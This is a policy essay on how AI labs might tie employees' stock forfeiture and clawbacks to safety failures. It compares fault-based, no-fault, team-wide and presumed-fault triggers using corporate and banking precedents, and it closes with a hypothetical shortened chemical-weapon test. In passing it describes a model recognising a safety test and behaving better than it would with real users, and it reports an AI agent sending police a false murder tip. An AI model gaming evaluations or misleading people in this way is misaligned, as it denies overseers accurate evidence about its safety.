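The pilot covered employees who took part in the wrongdoing. It covered their supervisors only if they knew about it or were "willfully blind" to it, meaning roughly that they deliberately avoided finding out. A supervisor who was merely careless could keep her pay. Among the possible triggers for a lab, this standard is close to recklessness and requires much more fault than negligence.

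Halfway through the pilot, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement Note* reported that sixteen companies had adopted compliance criteria and three had received fine reductions. The three were Albemarle, a chemicals producer, SAP, a software company, and TD Bank. All three withheld pay rather than clawing back what staff had already received. SAP had to defend its decision in court. Companies told the department that clawback lawsuits can cost more than they recover.

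Albemarle could withhold bonuses because it had a procedure for freezing them while people were still under suspicion. A lab would need a similar procedure. The researcher's stock vests at $250,000 a quarter, so without a freeze, $1 million would vest during a year-long investigation and no longer be subject to malus.

The department called the results positive, but it based this mostly on the number of companies that had adopted such terms. Its best evidence on behaviour comes from one unnamed company, which received more internal reports of possible problems after it began to consider compliance and the reporting of misconduct in annual reviews. The company also ran a publicity campaign among its staff at the time, so the reviews may not have caused the increase. And because the company changed only ordinary performance reviews, its experience is little evidence of how employees would respond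 to the threat of losing several million dollars.

It is unclear whether the Department of Justice's clawback pilot is still in force, because its three years ended in March 2026. That month the department issued a single corporate enforcement policy for nearly all criminal cases, replacing its divisions' separate policies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The firm's examples of replaced policies do not include the pilot, and the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* web page still lists it next to the new policy. A lab's lawyers would need to confirm that the fine reductions are still available before relying on them.

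### Boeing's safety clause

The pilot dealt with crimes such as bribery and money laundering, which are fairly different from a faulty model test. The clawback policy that Boeing adopted in June 2023 is a closer precedent because it covers product safety and applies to negligence (Boeing, 2023).

Under Boeing's safety clause, the board's pay committee may require an executive to repay incentive pay if he broke a law, a regulation or a company policy, or if he negligently supervised someone who did. The violation must have compromised the safety of a Boeing product or service. It must also have seriously harmed the company, its customers or the public, or be one that "reasonably could be expected to" do so. The pay committee must consult the board's Aerospace Safety Committee.

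Boeing's clause can apply even when nobody is hurt. If an executive negligently supervises an inspector who skips safety checks, Boeing can recover the executive's pay even if another inspector finds the defect before the aircraft flies. This fits the reasoning for requiring fault very well, since the executive was equally careless whether or not the plane crashed. A lab that copied the clause could act against a tester who faked a result on a model that turned out to be harmless, which it could not do under a trigger based only on a harmful event.

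The clause is much narrower in other ways. It applies only to executives, and the committee can choose not to use it. It also covers only incentive pay, as Rule 10D-1 defines it, so it leaves out stock that vests with time alone. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that such stock makes up 70% of its executive officers' long-term awards for 2026. A lab would have to rewrite the part of the clause that limits it to incentive pay.

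Boeing's executives have lost pay after a safety failure without any finding of fault. In January 2024 a door plug panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight, and production slowed afterwards. The performance stock that Boeing granted executives in 2023 depended on three years of cash flow and paid nothing. Boeing attributes this mainly to the slowdown, a strike and trouble with fixed-price contracts. The annual bonuses of more than 100,000 employees also depend on a shared score, and operational goals, including safety, made up a fifth of the 2025 score. So Boeing combines a fault-based clawback with pay that falls for everyone when the company does badly.

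Companies' use of fault-based policies is fairly weak evidence that these policies work best. Executives may accept them because they expect never to lose pay under one, and a board gives up almost nothing by adopting a discretionary clause. The policies do show that a company can write a negligence trigger for product safety and get its senior people to work under it.

### The missing standard of care

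A negligence trigger works only if a tribunal can say what reasonable care would have been. For a surgeon or a structural engineer, it can consult professional codes, textbooks, earlier cases and other practitioners. For an AI researcher, it has much less to go on. Suppose the researcher spent two weeks trying to make the model explain how to produce a biological weapon, and failed. After the release, a user succeeds with a method that the researcher would have needed a third week to find. It's hard to say whether a reasonable tester would have continued. Competent people at different labs might disagree, and a testing method that was good enough for one model may be too weak for the next, a few months later. People who judge her after the disaster will also tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

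This uncertainty weakens both arguments for fault. If investigators can't tell good testing from bad, their findings reveal little about the employee's conduct. And if she can't predict what they will count as negligent, she can't use the rule to decide what to do.

The leading labs have published safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply before a release. These can supply part of the missing standard. If the framework requires a biological weapons test and a researcher skipped it, the lab doesn't need an expert to decide whether she fell short. But the frameworks mostly set out what the company will do, so a lab would have to turn them into duties for particular people. The lab also writes its own framework, and managers who could lose stock for breaking its rules have a reason to keep them vague.

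A larger difficulty is that staff may do what the text requires and neglect everything else. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he came to think his early models were too narrow and moved to models in which employees have several tasks and firms motivate them with much more than money. A standard lesson of the later models is that strong rewards for tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from tasks it can't. If the framework lists biological and cyber risks, and the researcher notices that the model is unusually good at manipulating people, she may spend the afternoon documenting the listed tests instead.

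Writing down her worry could even hurt her. Recklessness requires that she knew of a serious risk, so a memo about manipulation would be evidence against her if she had signed off her part and the lab released the model anyway. She might reasonably prefer not to look for risks. The Justice Department's willful blindness test covers this, but only when someone can show that she deliberately avoided knowing.

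Supporters of a fault requirement can answer some of these objections well. A lab can forbid faking results, hiding failed tests or bypassing an approval without having a complete theory of careful AI research. It can also require employees to report any serious risk that the framework leaves out. The researcher could then protect herself by reporting her worry about manipulation. For harder questions of judgment, the lab could require recklessness for forfeiture and accept that some merely careless people will keep their stock.

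They can also point out that courts have found negligence where an industry had no settled standard. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. The case shows that a tribunal can decide what care required before an industry has settled on a custom. It is less reassuring for staff, because the owner learned of the standard only after losing the barges. A researcher in the same position could lose most of her wealth. I expect a negligence trigger to work tolerably for routine testing and badly for the parts of testing where the lab most needs original thought.

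### Whether a board would find fault

A board applying a fault standard may not want to find that a valued colleague was negligent. The researcher may be one of very few people who can do her job, and a rival would probably hire her if she left. A written finding against her could also help anyone suing the lab over the harm, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. The lab's lawyers might well advise the board not to make one.

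A board could also blame a junior tester to protect someone more senior, or punish a person who had caused trouble. The Justice Department warned in its pilot terms that prosecutors might see bad faith if a company pursued only whistleblowers or people it suspected of cooperating with the government. At a lab, a researcher who had publicly criticised a release would be an obvious target.

Little direct evidence shows how often boards avoid findings of fault. Only three of the sixteen companies had received the pilot's fine reduction by the halfway point, although every dollar of pay they withheld saved them another dollar in fines. Boards may have been reluctant to find fault, or the culprits may have already left with their money or worked in countries whose laws protect their pay.

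Supporters of a fault requirement reply that a lab can let people who don't depend on the researcher make the decision. The charter of Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee lets the chief engineer and the heads of safety and quality speak to its directors in private, and the committee advises on the safety part of executives' performance reviews. A lab could go further and use an outside panel. Supporters can also fairly argue that a reluctant board would be just as slow to use a discretionary no-fault trigger.

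The cost of investigating fault is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Holmström pointed out that an employer can save money by investigating only after a sufficiently bad outcome, and serious safety failures should be rare enough for a lab to investigate each one thoroughly. But a lab that investigated only after failures would miss a careless tester whose model happened to do no harm.

He also suggested random checks. A lab could pick a few tests each quarter and have outside experts repeat them. Reviewers would judge the work before they knew how the release had turned out, and usually before anyone had a reason to sue. If a check shows precisely what someone did and the penalty is large, even a small chance of a check can keep people careful. A $3 million penalty is large, but the checks would be precise only for work that outside experts know how to judge.

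## The case for forfeiture without fault

A fault requirement works only if investigators can tell careful work from careless work and the board acts on their findings. Defenders of no-fault recovery of executive pay doubt that boards will act. They also argue that executives should return some pay even if everyone agrees they did nothing wrong.

### Pay that nobody earned

In *Excess-Pay Clawbacks* (2011), the legal scholars Fried and Shilon argue that companies should have to recover any pay that executives received only because a performance figure was wrong. In one of their examples, a bookkeeping error inflates an executive's bonus by $200,000, although he and the company took every reasonable precaution. Fried and Shilon think he should return the money because he didn't earn it and the shareholders paid for it.

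The SEC gave much the same reason for Rule 10D-1, its no-fault rule on accounting errors. Fried and Shilon add that if executives can keep bonuses for results they never achieved, the gap in pay between a good year and a bad one shrinks, so they have less reason to aim for a good one.

On this view, recovery corrects an overpayment and isn't a penalty. A cashier who gives a customer $50 too much in change can ask for it back without accusing the customer of anything.

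A lab could apply the same reasoning to a bonus for passing a safety evaluation. Suppose it promises each member of a team $20,000 for every percentage point by which a new model's refusal rate on harmful requests exceeds 90%. The model appears to refuse 99%, so each member receives $180,000. Four months later, somebody discovers that the grading software had counted garbled answers as refusals. The lab regrades the saved answers and gets 94%. Each member should have received $80,000 and has to return $100,000. The lab doesn't need to find out who wrote the faulty software or whether anyone should have noticed the error.

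Some companies have already written terms for recovering pay that cover more than errors in their financial accounts. General Electric's 2010 policy, which Fried and Shilon quote, also covered inaccurate "performance metrics", although it applied only if the executive had behaved badly.

The lab in this example could work out the right bonus because it had kept the answers. Suppose instead that the model recognised the test and behaved better than it would with real users. The 99% would then be invalid, but nobody could say what the true figure was. Fried (2016), in *Rationalizing the Dodd-Frank Clawback*, raises this difficulty about pay tied to the share price. He thinks no-fault recovery suits pay based on accounting figures, which a company can recalculate, but not pay where the company would have to guess the right amount and defend its guess in court. A lab could avoid guessing by stating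 in advance that an invalid test counts as no result, so nobody earns the bonus until the model passes a valid one.

A lab could also wait before paying. Fried and Shilon describe "bonus banks", in which a company holds bonuses until it is confident that the figures behind them are right. A lab that held the $180,000 for a year could cancel the excess instead of trying to recover it from employees, and it would face less legal risk under California wage law.

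Recovering the excess does little to deter cheating, though. A researcher who rigged the grading software would return the $100,000 she gained by cheating and be no worse off than if she had been honest. If the lab caught only half of the rigged tests, she would still earn more on average by rigging them. The lab would also need a fault-based penalty.

Fried also doubts that no-fault recovery changes the behaviour of anyone below a company's top five executives. He argues that people below that level have less influence over the accounts and mostly want to please the bosses who decide their pay and promotion. A tester at a lab has far more influence over a safety evaluation than a junior executive has over earnings. But if her manager badly wants the model to pass, the prospect of returning a bonus may not matter much to her either.

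This reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary stock, which the researcher receives for her work rather than for a test result. If the award vested only if no safety failure occurred, a court might accept that she had not earned it, but a lab could make any penalty look like unearned pay by drafting it this way. The moral argument holds only if the money was payment for a result that turned out not to exist.

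Fried and Shilon draw a similar line. Under Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an officer can lose all of his incentive pay for a year, including the part he properly earned, and they accept that a misconduct requirement may be desirable there. Many restatements have innocent causes, so without that requirement the law would work like a heavy tax on incentive pay. Taking a researcher's ordinary stock is much closer to this than to recovering an inflated bonus, so their argument gives little support for doing it without fault.

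In 2010 the Squam Lake group of financial economists made a proposal that resembles no-fault forfeiture after a disaster. It suggested that banks and similar firms hold back part of their senior managers' pay, and that all of those managers forfeit it if the firm went bankrupt or needed extraordinary government help. The managers would have properly earned this money, so the case for taking it has to rest on deterrence, and the proposal covers only senior managers.

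### Leaving the board less room to excuse people

Fried and Shilon examined the recovery policies of 485 large American companies in mid-2010, before the no-fault rule existed. Nearly half had no policy on excess pay. Of the 225 with clear policies, 81% let directors decide whether to recover the money. Only six companies required recovery whether or not there was misconduct.

Directors have little to gain from using that discretion. A typical independent director owned about 0.005% of the company's shares, so recovering $10 million from an executive would make her holding worth $500 more. To get it, she might have to embarrass someone who had helped put her on the board and answer hostile questions from his lawyers. When Las Vegas Sands accidentally paid its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, an extra $1 million for 2005, the board's pay committee voted three to one to let him keep it. Fried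 cites a study that found three reported recoveries among 242 companies that had recovery policies and restated their accounts between 2007 and 2012.

A misconduct requirement gives directors another way to avoid forfeiture, because they can decide that no misconduct occurred. Even if the terms make forfeiture mandatory after a finding of fault, somebody still has to make that finding. This is why people who want automatic forfeiture tend to want it without a fault requirement.

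In *Clawback Provisions in Executive Compensation Contracts*, Stark calls for a "mechanical" approach, in which measurable criteria determine whether executives must return pay and the board has little say. Companies could instead give the decision to an outside body with enough resources to enforce it, but she sees little reason to expect them to do so voluntarily. She supports mechanical clawbacks somewhat reluctantly, as a way to make clawbacks effective if investors insist on them. She suspects that clawbacks of pay based on figures that later prove false may be unnecessary, and that clawbacks for misconduct may be unenforceable in some countries.

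Discretion can also make recovery more expensive, because an executive who thinks the board might give up has good reason to fight. Fried and Shilon propose that a company commit to spending $10 million, if necessary, to recover $5 million, because an executive who is certain to lose the money gains nothing by manipulating the figures. Lab staff would also have less reason to lobby the board or threaten to leave if the board couldn't spare them. But the commitment can deter a trigger only if people can choose whether it occurs. Committing to cancel stock after an accident that staff could not have prevented would not make such accidents less likely.

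The evidence about directors concerns chief executives and their close colleagues. Most directors of a lab will never have met the researcher, so they may find it easy to cancel her stock. A board with discretion could therefore spare the head of research and penalise the testers. An automatic rule would at least apply to both, and supporters of a fault requirement don't have an easy answer to that.

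Even with an automatic rule, someone has to decide that a safety failure has happened. A lab could limit disputes by setting numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model law from a group that campaigns on AI risk, defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A board would find it hard to dispute a death toll, though it could still dispute whether the model was responsible. These thresholds would exclude nearly everything a lab is likely to face in an ordinary year, such as the theft of a dangerous model that the thieves have not yet used. If the lab added "a serious breach of our safety rules" to cover such cases, the board would again have discretion over what counts as a failure.

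### When only the team's result is visible

Holmström's 1979 paper supports much of the case for requiring fault, but he later supplied a theory for penalising a whole team. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) covers the case where an employer can see what a team produces but not what each member contributed.

Suppose six testers share equally in the value of their work. An extra week of checking by one of them is worth $30,000 to the lab and costs her $10,000 worth of effort. Her share of the benefit is only $5,000, so she doesn't do it. The other five reason the same way, and the lab loses six worthwhile weeks of checking to what economists call free riding.

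In general, let x be the value of the team's work, aᵢ the care that member i takes, vᵢ(aᵢ) what that care costs her, and sᵢ(x) her pay. She takes more care until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost:

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Member i's best level of care for the team and the lab together satisfies ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). She will choose that level only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning her own pay rises or falls by a full dollar with every dollar of value. But if the team's pay always adds up to x, the members' shares of an extra dollar add up to 1, so the six of them can't each have a share of 1.

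Holmström solved this by dropping the requirement that the members' pay add up to the value of what they produce. The employer sets a target equal to what the team would produce if everybody took proper care. The members divide the full value if the team reaches the target, but if it falls short they lose their pay and the employer keeps the money. A tester who skips her week of checking then risks her whole payment instead of one sixth of the damage. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) calls such an employer an external "budget breaker". A lab would act as one by cancelling the whole team's stock instead of sharing it among colleagues. Staff might suspect the lab of declaring failures to save money, but it could address that suspicion by giving the stock to the victims instead.

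In this simple version, a bad result proves that somebody was careless, but an AI disaster can happen even when everyone has done their work perfectly. Suppose the chance of serious misuse is 5% if all six testers are careless and 2% if all six are careful, and each tester contributes half a percentage point to the difference. A tester who would lose $3 million if the misuse happened gains $15,000 on average by taking care, which is more than the $10,000 that the week of checking costs her. Now suppose 5,000 employees contribute equally to the same three-point reduction. Each of them gains only $18 on average by taking care, and hardly anyone would change their behavior for that. The theory therefore supports penalties for small teams much better than for a whole lab.

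The six careful testers would still face a 2% chance of losing $3 million each. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that Holmström's result holds for people who don't mind risk and generally fails for people who do. A researcher with three quarters of her wealth at stake almost certainly minds. For such teams, Rasmusen suggests a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result. The contract still pays out the full total, so the member who is spared collects what the others lose. A lab would be unwise to use this contract, because it would give one of its testers a chance of getting rich from a disaster.

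Supporters of group penalties also expect colleagues to watch one another. This goes beyond Holmström's result. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the problem with team members who can't see each other's effort any better than the employer can, but real colleagues often can. The tester at the next desk may know long before a manager does that the researcher ignored several failed runs. Under a fault-based trigger she risks no stock by keeping quiet, but if the whole team could lose its stock, she has a strong reason to speak up before the release.

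After the release, the same penalty gives the whole team a reason to hide the mistake. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) models colleagues who know things about a project that their employer doesn't and who can collude against the employer.

Group results matter most when the employer has no other evidence. *Monitoring Team Members* (2022) starts with the simple case of a firm that can steer its workers towards the pattern of effort it prefers. Such a firm does best to use every statistically relevant sign of each worker's effort. A lab has many such signs, because its systems usually record who ran a test and who reviewed the code. If those records show that one tester did her part thoroughly, the lab would be ignoring information by treating her like the others. But records can show that she ran 400 tests without showing whether she chose the right ones. The team's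 result may be the best evidence the lab gets of that kind of judgment, which a negligence standard also handles badly.

### Strict liability for AI companies

In 2026 politicians, campaigners and lawyers debated whether the labs themselves should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm from their models however careful they had been. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) linked the growing interest to a series of incidents in which AI agents had done things nobody wanted. In one of them, an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

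The Future of Life Institute wants developers of the most powerful models to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that developing such models, like blasting, remains risky even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has the evidence. The law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping wild animals. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that AI probably fits the legal category of abnormally dangerous activities. One obstacle is that this category excludes activities in common use. Desai thinks lawyers could meet that test for a rogue AI that most people can't access, but an ordinary chatbot would be a harder case.

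Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to go further and make both makers and users of advanced models criminally and civilly liable. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules in Europe after a proposed directive was withdrawn.

Critics question whether courts would impose strict liability and whether its effects would be good. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing anyway, as they have in computer security. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push labs into competing with their own customers. Hyperdimensional's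 *How Should AI Liability Work?* raises the possibility that tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, could end the software industry's dynamism. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation.

The advocates' point about hidden evidence is strong. Lawfare, a legal publication, traces strict liability for manufacturers to a similar concern in the mid-twentieth century, when judges recognised that the public could not see into factories. But the problem can sometimes be solved. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

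Making a lab pay without fault doesn't by itself justify making its staff do the same, because the hidden-evidence argument mostly doesn't apply inside the company. A victim can't read the lab's test records or question its researchers, but the lab can do both before it decides whether to cancel anyone's stock.

A company is also much better at bearing the loss. It can buy insurance, raise its prices, and spread the rest among shareholders who own many other investments. The researcher can't realistically insure her unvested stock, and most of her wealth depends on one employer. The Future of Life Institute says the worst disasters would be too large for any insurer, which weakens the contrast somewhat. But damages on that scale might also bankrupt the lab, and forfeiture would then take stock already worth very little.

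The most important difference between a lab and a researcher is that the lab can change what it builds and releases. It can delay a release, offer the model to fewer customers, or build a weaker one. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to ask whether it should release a model at all. Under a negligence rule, it might ask only whether it tested the model with reasonable care. A researcher usually makes none of these decisions. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes AI engineers as acting at the direction of companies that pursue profit, and proposes licensing them partly to give them more control. For now, a researcher can avoid taking part only by resigning, which would cost her the unvested stock anyway. The argument applies much better to a chief executive who can stop a release.

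Strict liability for the company would not commit it to any particular forfeiture rule for its staff. A lab that was liable for every disaster would want whatever pay terms prevented the most harm at a reasonable cost, and those terms might well allow forfeiture only when an employee was at fault.

### Taking stock from people who could not have prevented the harm

The main objection to no-fault forfeiture is that it takes pay from people who could have done nothing to prevent the harm. The billing engineer had no part in the release, and the careful tester did everything the lab could reasonably ask of her. Both would lose stock they had worked for.

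One defense of forfeiture without fault is that employees knew the terms. Stark describes clawbacks as based on the idea that executives should know in advance that they could lose pay if things go wrong. People who join a start-up already accept that their stock may become worthless for reasons they can't control. This is a good answer to the complaint that forfeiture would come as a surprise, provided that the lab defines the event clearly and applies the rule only to new grants. It is less convincing when every leading lab offers the same terms, or when an employee of several years can refuse them only by giving up future stock. Employees' agreement to the terms also doesn't show that the forfeiture serves a purpose.

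A cap would make the loss easier to bear. If the lab could cancel at most 10% of anyone's unvested stock, the researcher would lose $300,000 and keep $2.7 million. But the cap would reduce her incentive to take care in the same proportion. In the example of the six testers, taking care would save her $1,500 on average instead of $15,000, which is less than the $10,000 that the week of checking costs her.

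The lab could also pay people for bearing the risk. A 2% chance of losing $300,000 costs $6,000 on average, and a cautious person would want somewhat more than that. If the lab pays it, the careful tester has less to complain about, because she was paid for a risk she accepted. The same payment might satisfy the billing engineer, but the lab would gain nothing from it, because his care has no effect on the model. Supporters of no-fault forfeiture would do better to confine it to small teams whose members can affect the result and see one another's work.

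## The case for triggers between the two

A lab can use different triggers for different employees. It could require proof of fault before it takes a tester's stock but not before it takes the chief executive's. It could also take a small share of stock from a whole team after a disaster, and a large share only from people who behaved badly.

The argument for mixing triggers is that investigators have better evidence about some employees than others. A tester's work leaves records, so investigators can often judge it fairly. A senior manager affects safety through deadlines, budgets and the questions he asks in meetings, which leave much less evidence. Holmström's principle can then support penalising a manager for a disaster in his own area, because the disaster may be the best available evidence of how he ran that area. He could also have done more than most people to prevent it.

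### British rules on bankers' pay

British banks already work under rules that mix fault-based and no-fault triggers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes most of these rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, also applies them.

The *Remuneration* part of the PRA's rulebook covers "material risk takers", staff whose work can seriously change how much risk a bank runs. They include directors, heads of large business units, heads of risk and compliance, and people who can approve very large loans. A bank must defer at least 40% of such a person's bonus for four years or more, and 60% of anything above £660,000. The main rules do not apply to small banks, or to people who earn no more than £660,000 with no more than 33% of it in variable pay such as bonuses. At a lab, a similar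 definition might include the researcher who signs off a weapons test, but would leave out the engineer who maintains the billing system.

A bank should use malus when there is "reasonable evidence of employee misbehaviour or material error", when the bank or the employee's business unit has a "material failure of risk management", or when either suffers a serious financial downturn. The first two can also lead to clawback, but a downturn cannot.

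The rules require different amounts of fault for these events. Misbehaviour is the employee's own, though the bank needs only reasonable evidence of it. A material error could be an honest mistake, and a downturn may have nothing to do with her work. A failure of risk management happens to the bank or the unit, and the malus rule doesn't require her to have caused it. But clawing back vested pay after such a failure requires a closer link, so the bank must first consider how close she was to the failure and how much responsibility she had.

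A lab could copy most of this. It would have little use for the downturn trigger, because employees who hold its stock already lose money when the company does badly. It would need to define failed risk management for itself, for example as releasing a model without an approval that its safety framework requires. It could also cut pay when nobody was hurt. Under the PRA's guidance on these rules, also called *Remuneration* (2025), a failure of risk management can justify a cut even if the bank lost nothing.

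Banks must be able to claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it, even if the employee leaves. Separate rules cover bonuses that a new employer replaces. For the most senior managers, banks can extend the period to ten years or more during an investigation. Banks must also make staff promise not to insure themselves against these losses, which is stricter than Rule 10D-1.

The long clawback period matters because problems come to light slowly. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), which finalises its latest reforms, reports that banks had discovered about 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision that caused them, but less than half within three. A bonus that vests evenly over four years would have partly vested before many of these problems were discovered. Even more of a lab stock grant would have vested, because staff usually receive the grant before they do the work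 it pays for, so vesting starts sooner. Harm from an AI model may well appear faster than losses on a bad loan, but a lab that used malus alone would be depending on that.

### Managers who did not cause the failure

The PRA tells banks not to confine pay cuts to the people directly to blame. After a serious failure or misconduct, banks should also consider cutting the pay of anyone who knew about it, or reasonably should have known, and did too little to report or fix it. They should consider the same for people who were indirectly responsible because of their role or seniority, including the senior staff who set the bank's culture and strategy, and for senior people in departments such as compliance if weaknesses there contributed to the failure.

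As a trigger for a lab, the test of what someone should have known is close to negligence. Responsibility based on seniority is a true responsibility trigger, since a manager could meet it without doing anything wrong. But the PRA lets banks consider blame when deciding how much of a bonus to cut. A manager who supervised well might lose 10% of a deferred bonus, while one who ignored warnings might lose all of it.

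Under the guidance, a bank should also set out in advance what kinds of case can lead to a cut and who decides. It should freeze vesting for people under investigation, let them make their case, and give them written reasons afterwards.

In practice, banks mostly spared their senior managers. The PRA and FCA's consultation paper *CP16/24* (2024) reports a PRA staff analysis of risk events that had led banks to apply malus to some employees. In 80% of those events, no senior manager's pay was affected. Senior managers here are people in top posts that regulators oversee individually.

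Some of those managers probably deserved to keep their pay, because even a good supervisor can miss a fraud by one trader. But the bank had thought each of these events serious enough to cost somebody money, and the PRA had already told banks in its guidance to look beyond the direct culprits. A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform*, a law firm's commentary, adds that many firms already had well-established ways of considering whether their most senior people were indirectly accountable. These procedures were evidently not enough to make banks cut senior pay often.

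The PRA responded by turning part of its guidance into a rule, which took effect on October 16, 2025. A bank must now set criteria for cutting pay that cover cases where it is reasonable to hold a risk taker responsible because of her role or seniority. The bank must consider a cut whenever someone meets the criteria. The PRA and FCA expected senior staff to improve controls once failures below them affected their own pay.

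It is too early to know whether they were right. The rule applies only to performance years that began after it took effect. At a bank whose year starts in January, it first covers bonuses for 2026, which banks usually award early the following year.

British banks already have the list of responsible people that a lab would need for a responsibility trigger. Separate rules require them to write down each senior manager's responsibilities, and the PRA expects them to break those duties into documented tasks.

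### Making the employee prove she was careful

Under presumed fault, an employee loses the stock unless she shows that she took proper care. The standard of care can be the same as under a negligence trigger, where the lab has to prove that she was careless.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Suppose a manager shortened a safety test and nobody recorded why. Under an ordinary fault rule, he would probably keep his stock because the lab couldn't show that his reasons were bad. If the rule presumed fault, he would have to show that his reasons were good, and without a record he would lose the stock. The presumption therefore gives him a reason to write down his thinking at the time, while an ordinary fault rule can discourage him from doing so.

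A presumption also makes forfeiture easier for a board that doesn't want to find a colleague negligent. The manager loses the stock unless they offer a convincing defence, so the directors don't have to find negligence.

American law already contains a rule of this kind for pay. When the government winds up a large financial company under special powers in the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can sue executives who were "substantially responsible" for the failure. It can recover up to two years of their pay, or more if there was fraud. According to the rule's official online text, the eCFR's *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors*, the chairman, chief executive, president and finance chief are presumed responsible unless they show that they used the skill and care of an ordinarily prudent person in their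 position. For most other executives, the FDIC has to prove that they were careless and that their carelessness contributed to the company's failure.

A lab should copy the rule's exception for executives hired in the company's last two years to help stop its decline. The presumption doesn't cover them, although the FDIC can still try to prove that they were at fault. Without a similar exception, a lab with a weak testing program would struggle to recruit someone to fix it, because any disaster in her first year would count against her.

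Britain nearly adopted a presumption that would have made a senior banker liable for a breach in his area unless he could show that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The presumption would have applied to penalties imposed by regulators, not to pay. *A change of heart* (Venkata, 2016) recounts that a parliamentary commission on banking standards had strongly recommended it and that the government and both regulators had supported it. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that the presumption would not take effect when the new regime for senior managers began the following March, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2015). Regulators instead have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 Commencement No 1* (2016) explains.

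Critics had called the presumption draconian. Many argued that it could discourage people from taking senior jobs, according to Global Custodian's *UK Treasury retreats on provisions in SM&CR*. The Building Societies Association's *Bank of England Strengthening Accountability Brief* objects to "unfair procedural devices" and points out that English law normally puts the burden of proof on the accuser. Yet the same brief describes the problem the presumption was meant to solve. Ten banks had been responsible for about 91.5% of the fines since the start of 2013, but the Association could find only a tiny number of fined individuals, all relatively junior.

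The fairness objection is stronger against a public penalty than against a condition that an employee accepts in return for a stock award. But a researcher who stands to lose $3 million may not feel the difference. She would also need the lab's records to defend herself. If the lab dismissed her after the disaster and closed her accounts, she might be unable to prove that she had run every test. A fair presumption would have to guarantee her access to those records and a hearing before people who do not report to her manager.

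### No fault for executives, or for small sums

A lab could keep a fault requirement for most staff and drop it for a handful of executives. Executives can delay or cancel a release, and their pay can include compensation for the extra risk of forfeiture. Rule 10D-1 already applies to executive officers regardless of fault after accounting errors.

People disagree about when such a rule stops requiring fault. The RECOUP Act, a bill debated in the United States in 2024, would let the FDIC take up to two years' pay from senior executives "responsible" for a bank's failure. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, and the banking historian Charles Goodhart supported its clawback provision. Davis Polk's *Strict liability for bank leadership* (2024) calls the provision unnecessary and unwise. The provision would amount to strict liability only if an executive could be "responsible" for a failure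 merely by having been in charge. A lab that made "responsible" employees forfeit deferred pay without defining the word would face the same dispute.

An executives-only rule also requires that executives hold pay that can be forfeited. A founder's shares may have vested years before the disaster, so the lab would have to put some of them under clawback terms or give him new stock subject to the trigger.

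In a tiered design, the lab takes a small share of an employee's deferred stock without proving fault and a much larger share if it proves fault. British regulators allow something similar. The FCA's *Guidance on ex post risk adjustment variable remuneration* tells firms to focus mainly on individuals and to consider collective cuts when failings are widespread. The PRA accepts that a bank may shrink the bonus pool of a unit or the whole firm as well as cut individuals' pay.

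How much the no-fault part adds depends on how good the investigations are. In the earlier example, misuse has a 1% chance of happening if the researcher tests carefully and a 5% chance if she doesn't. Investigators never blame a careful tester, and a careless one whom they catch loses all $3 million of her stock. If they catch half of the careless testers, carelessness costs her $75,000 on average. If the lab also takes 10% of her stock after any misuse, whatever the investigators find, a careful tester loses $3,000 on average and a careless one loses $82,500. Her financial incentive to take care rises by only $4,500, from $75,000 to $79,500.

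If investigators catch one careless tester in ten, the fault rule alone gives a tester a $15,000 incentive to take care, and adding the 10% no-fault cut raises it to $25,500. The no-fault cut adds little at a lab that investigates well and much more at one that investigates badly, but it costs careful employees the same at both.

### One incident under four triggers

Suppose a lab's protocol requires three weeks of testing to see whether a new model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The release is late, so the testing manager rewrites the protocol to require one week. The evaluator, who is the researcher with $3 million of unvested stock, runs every remaining test, and the model passes. The manager tells the chief executive that the model passed but not that testing was shortened, and the chief executive approves the release. A month later, a user makes a nerve agent with the model's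 help and injures sixty people. The second week of testing would have exposed the weakness. A speech recognition researcher at the lab had nothing to do with any of this.

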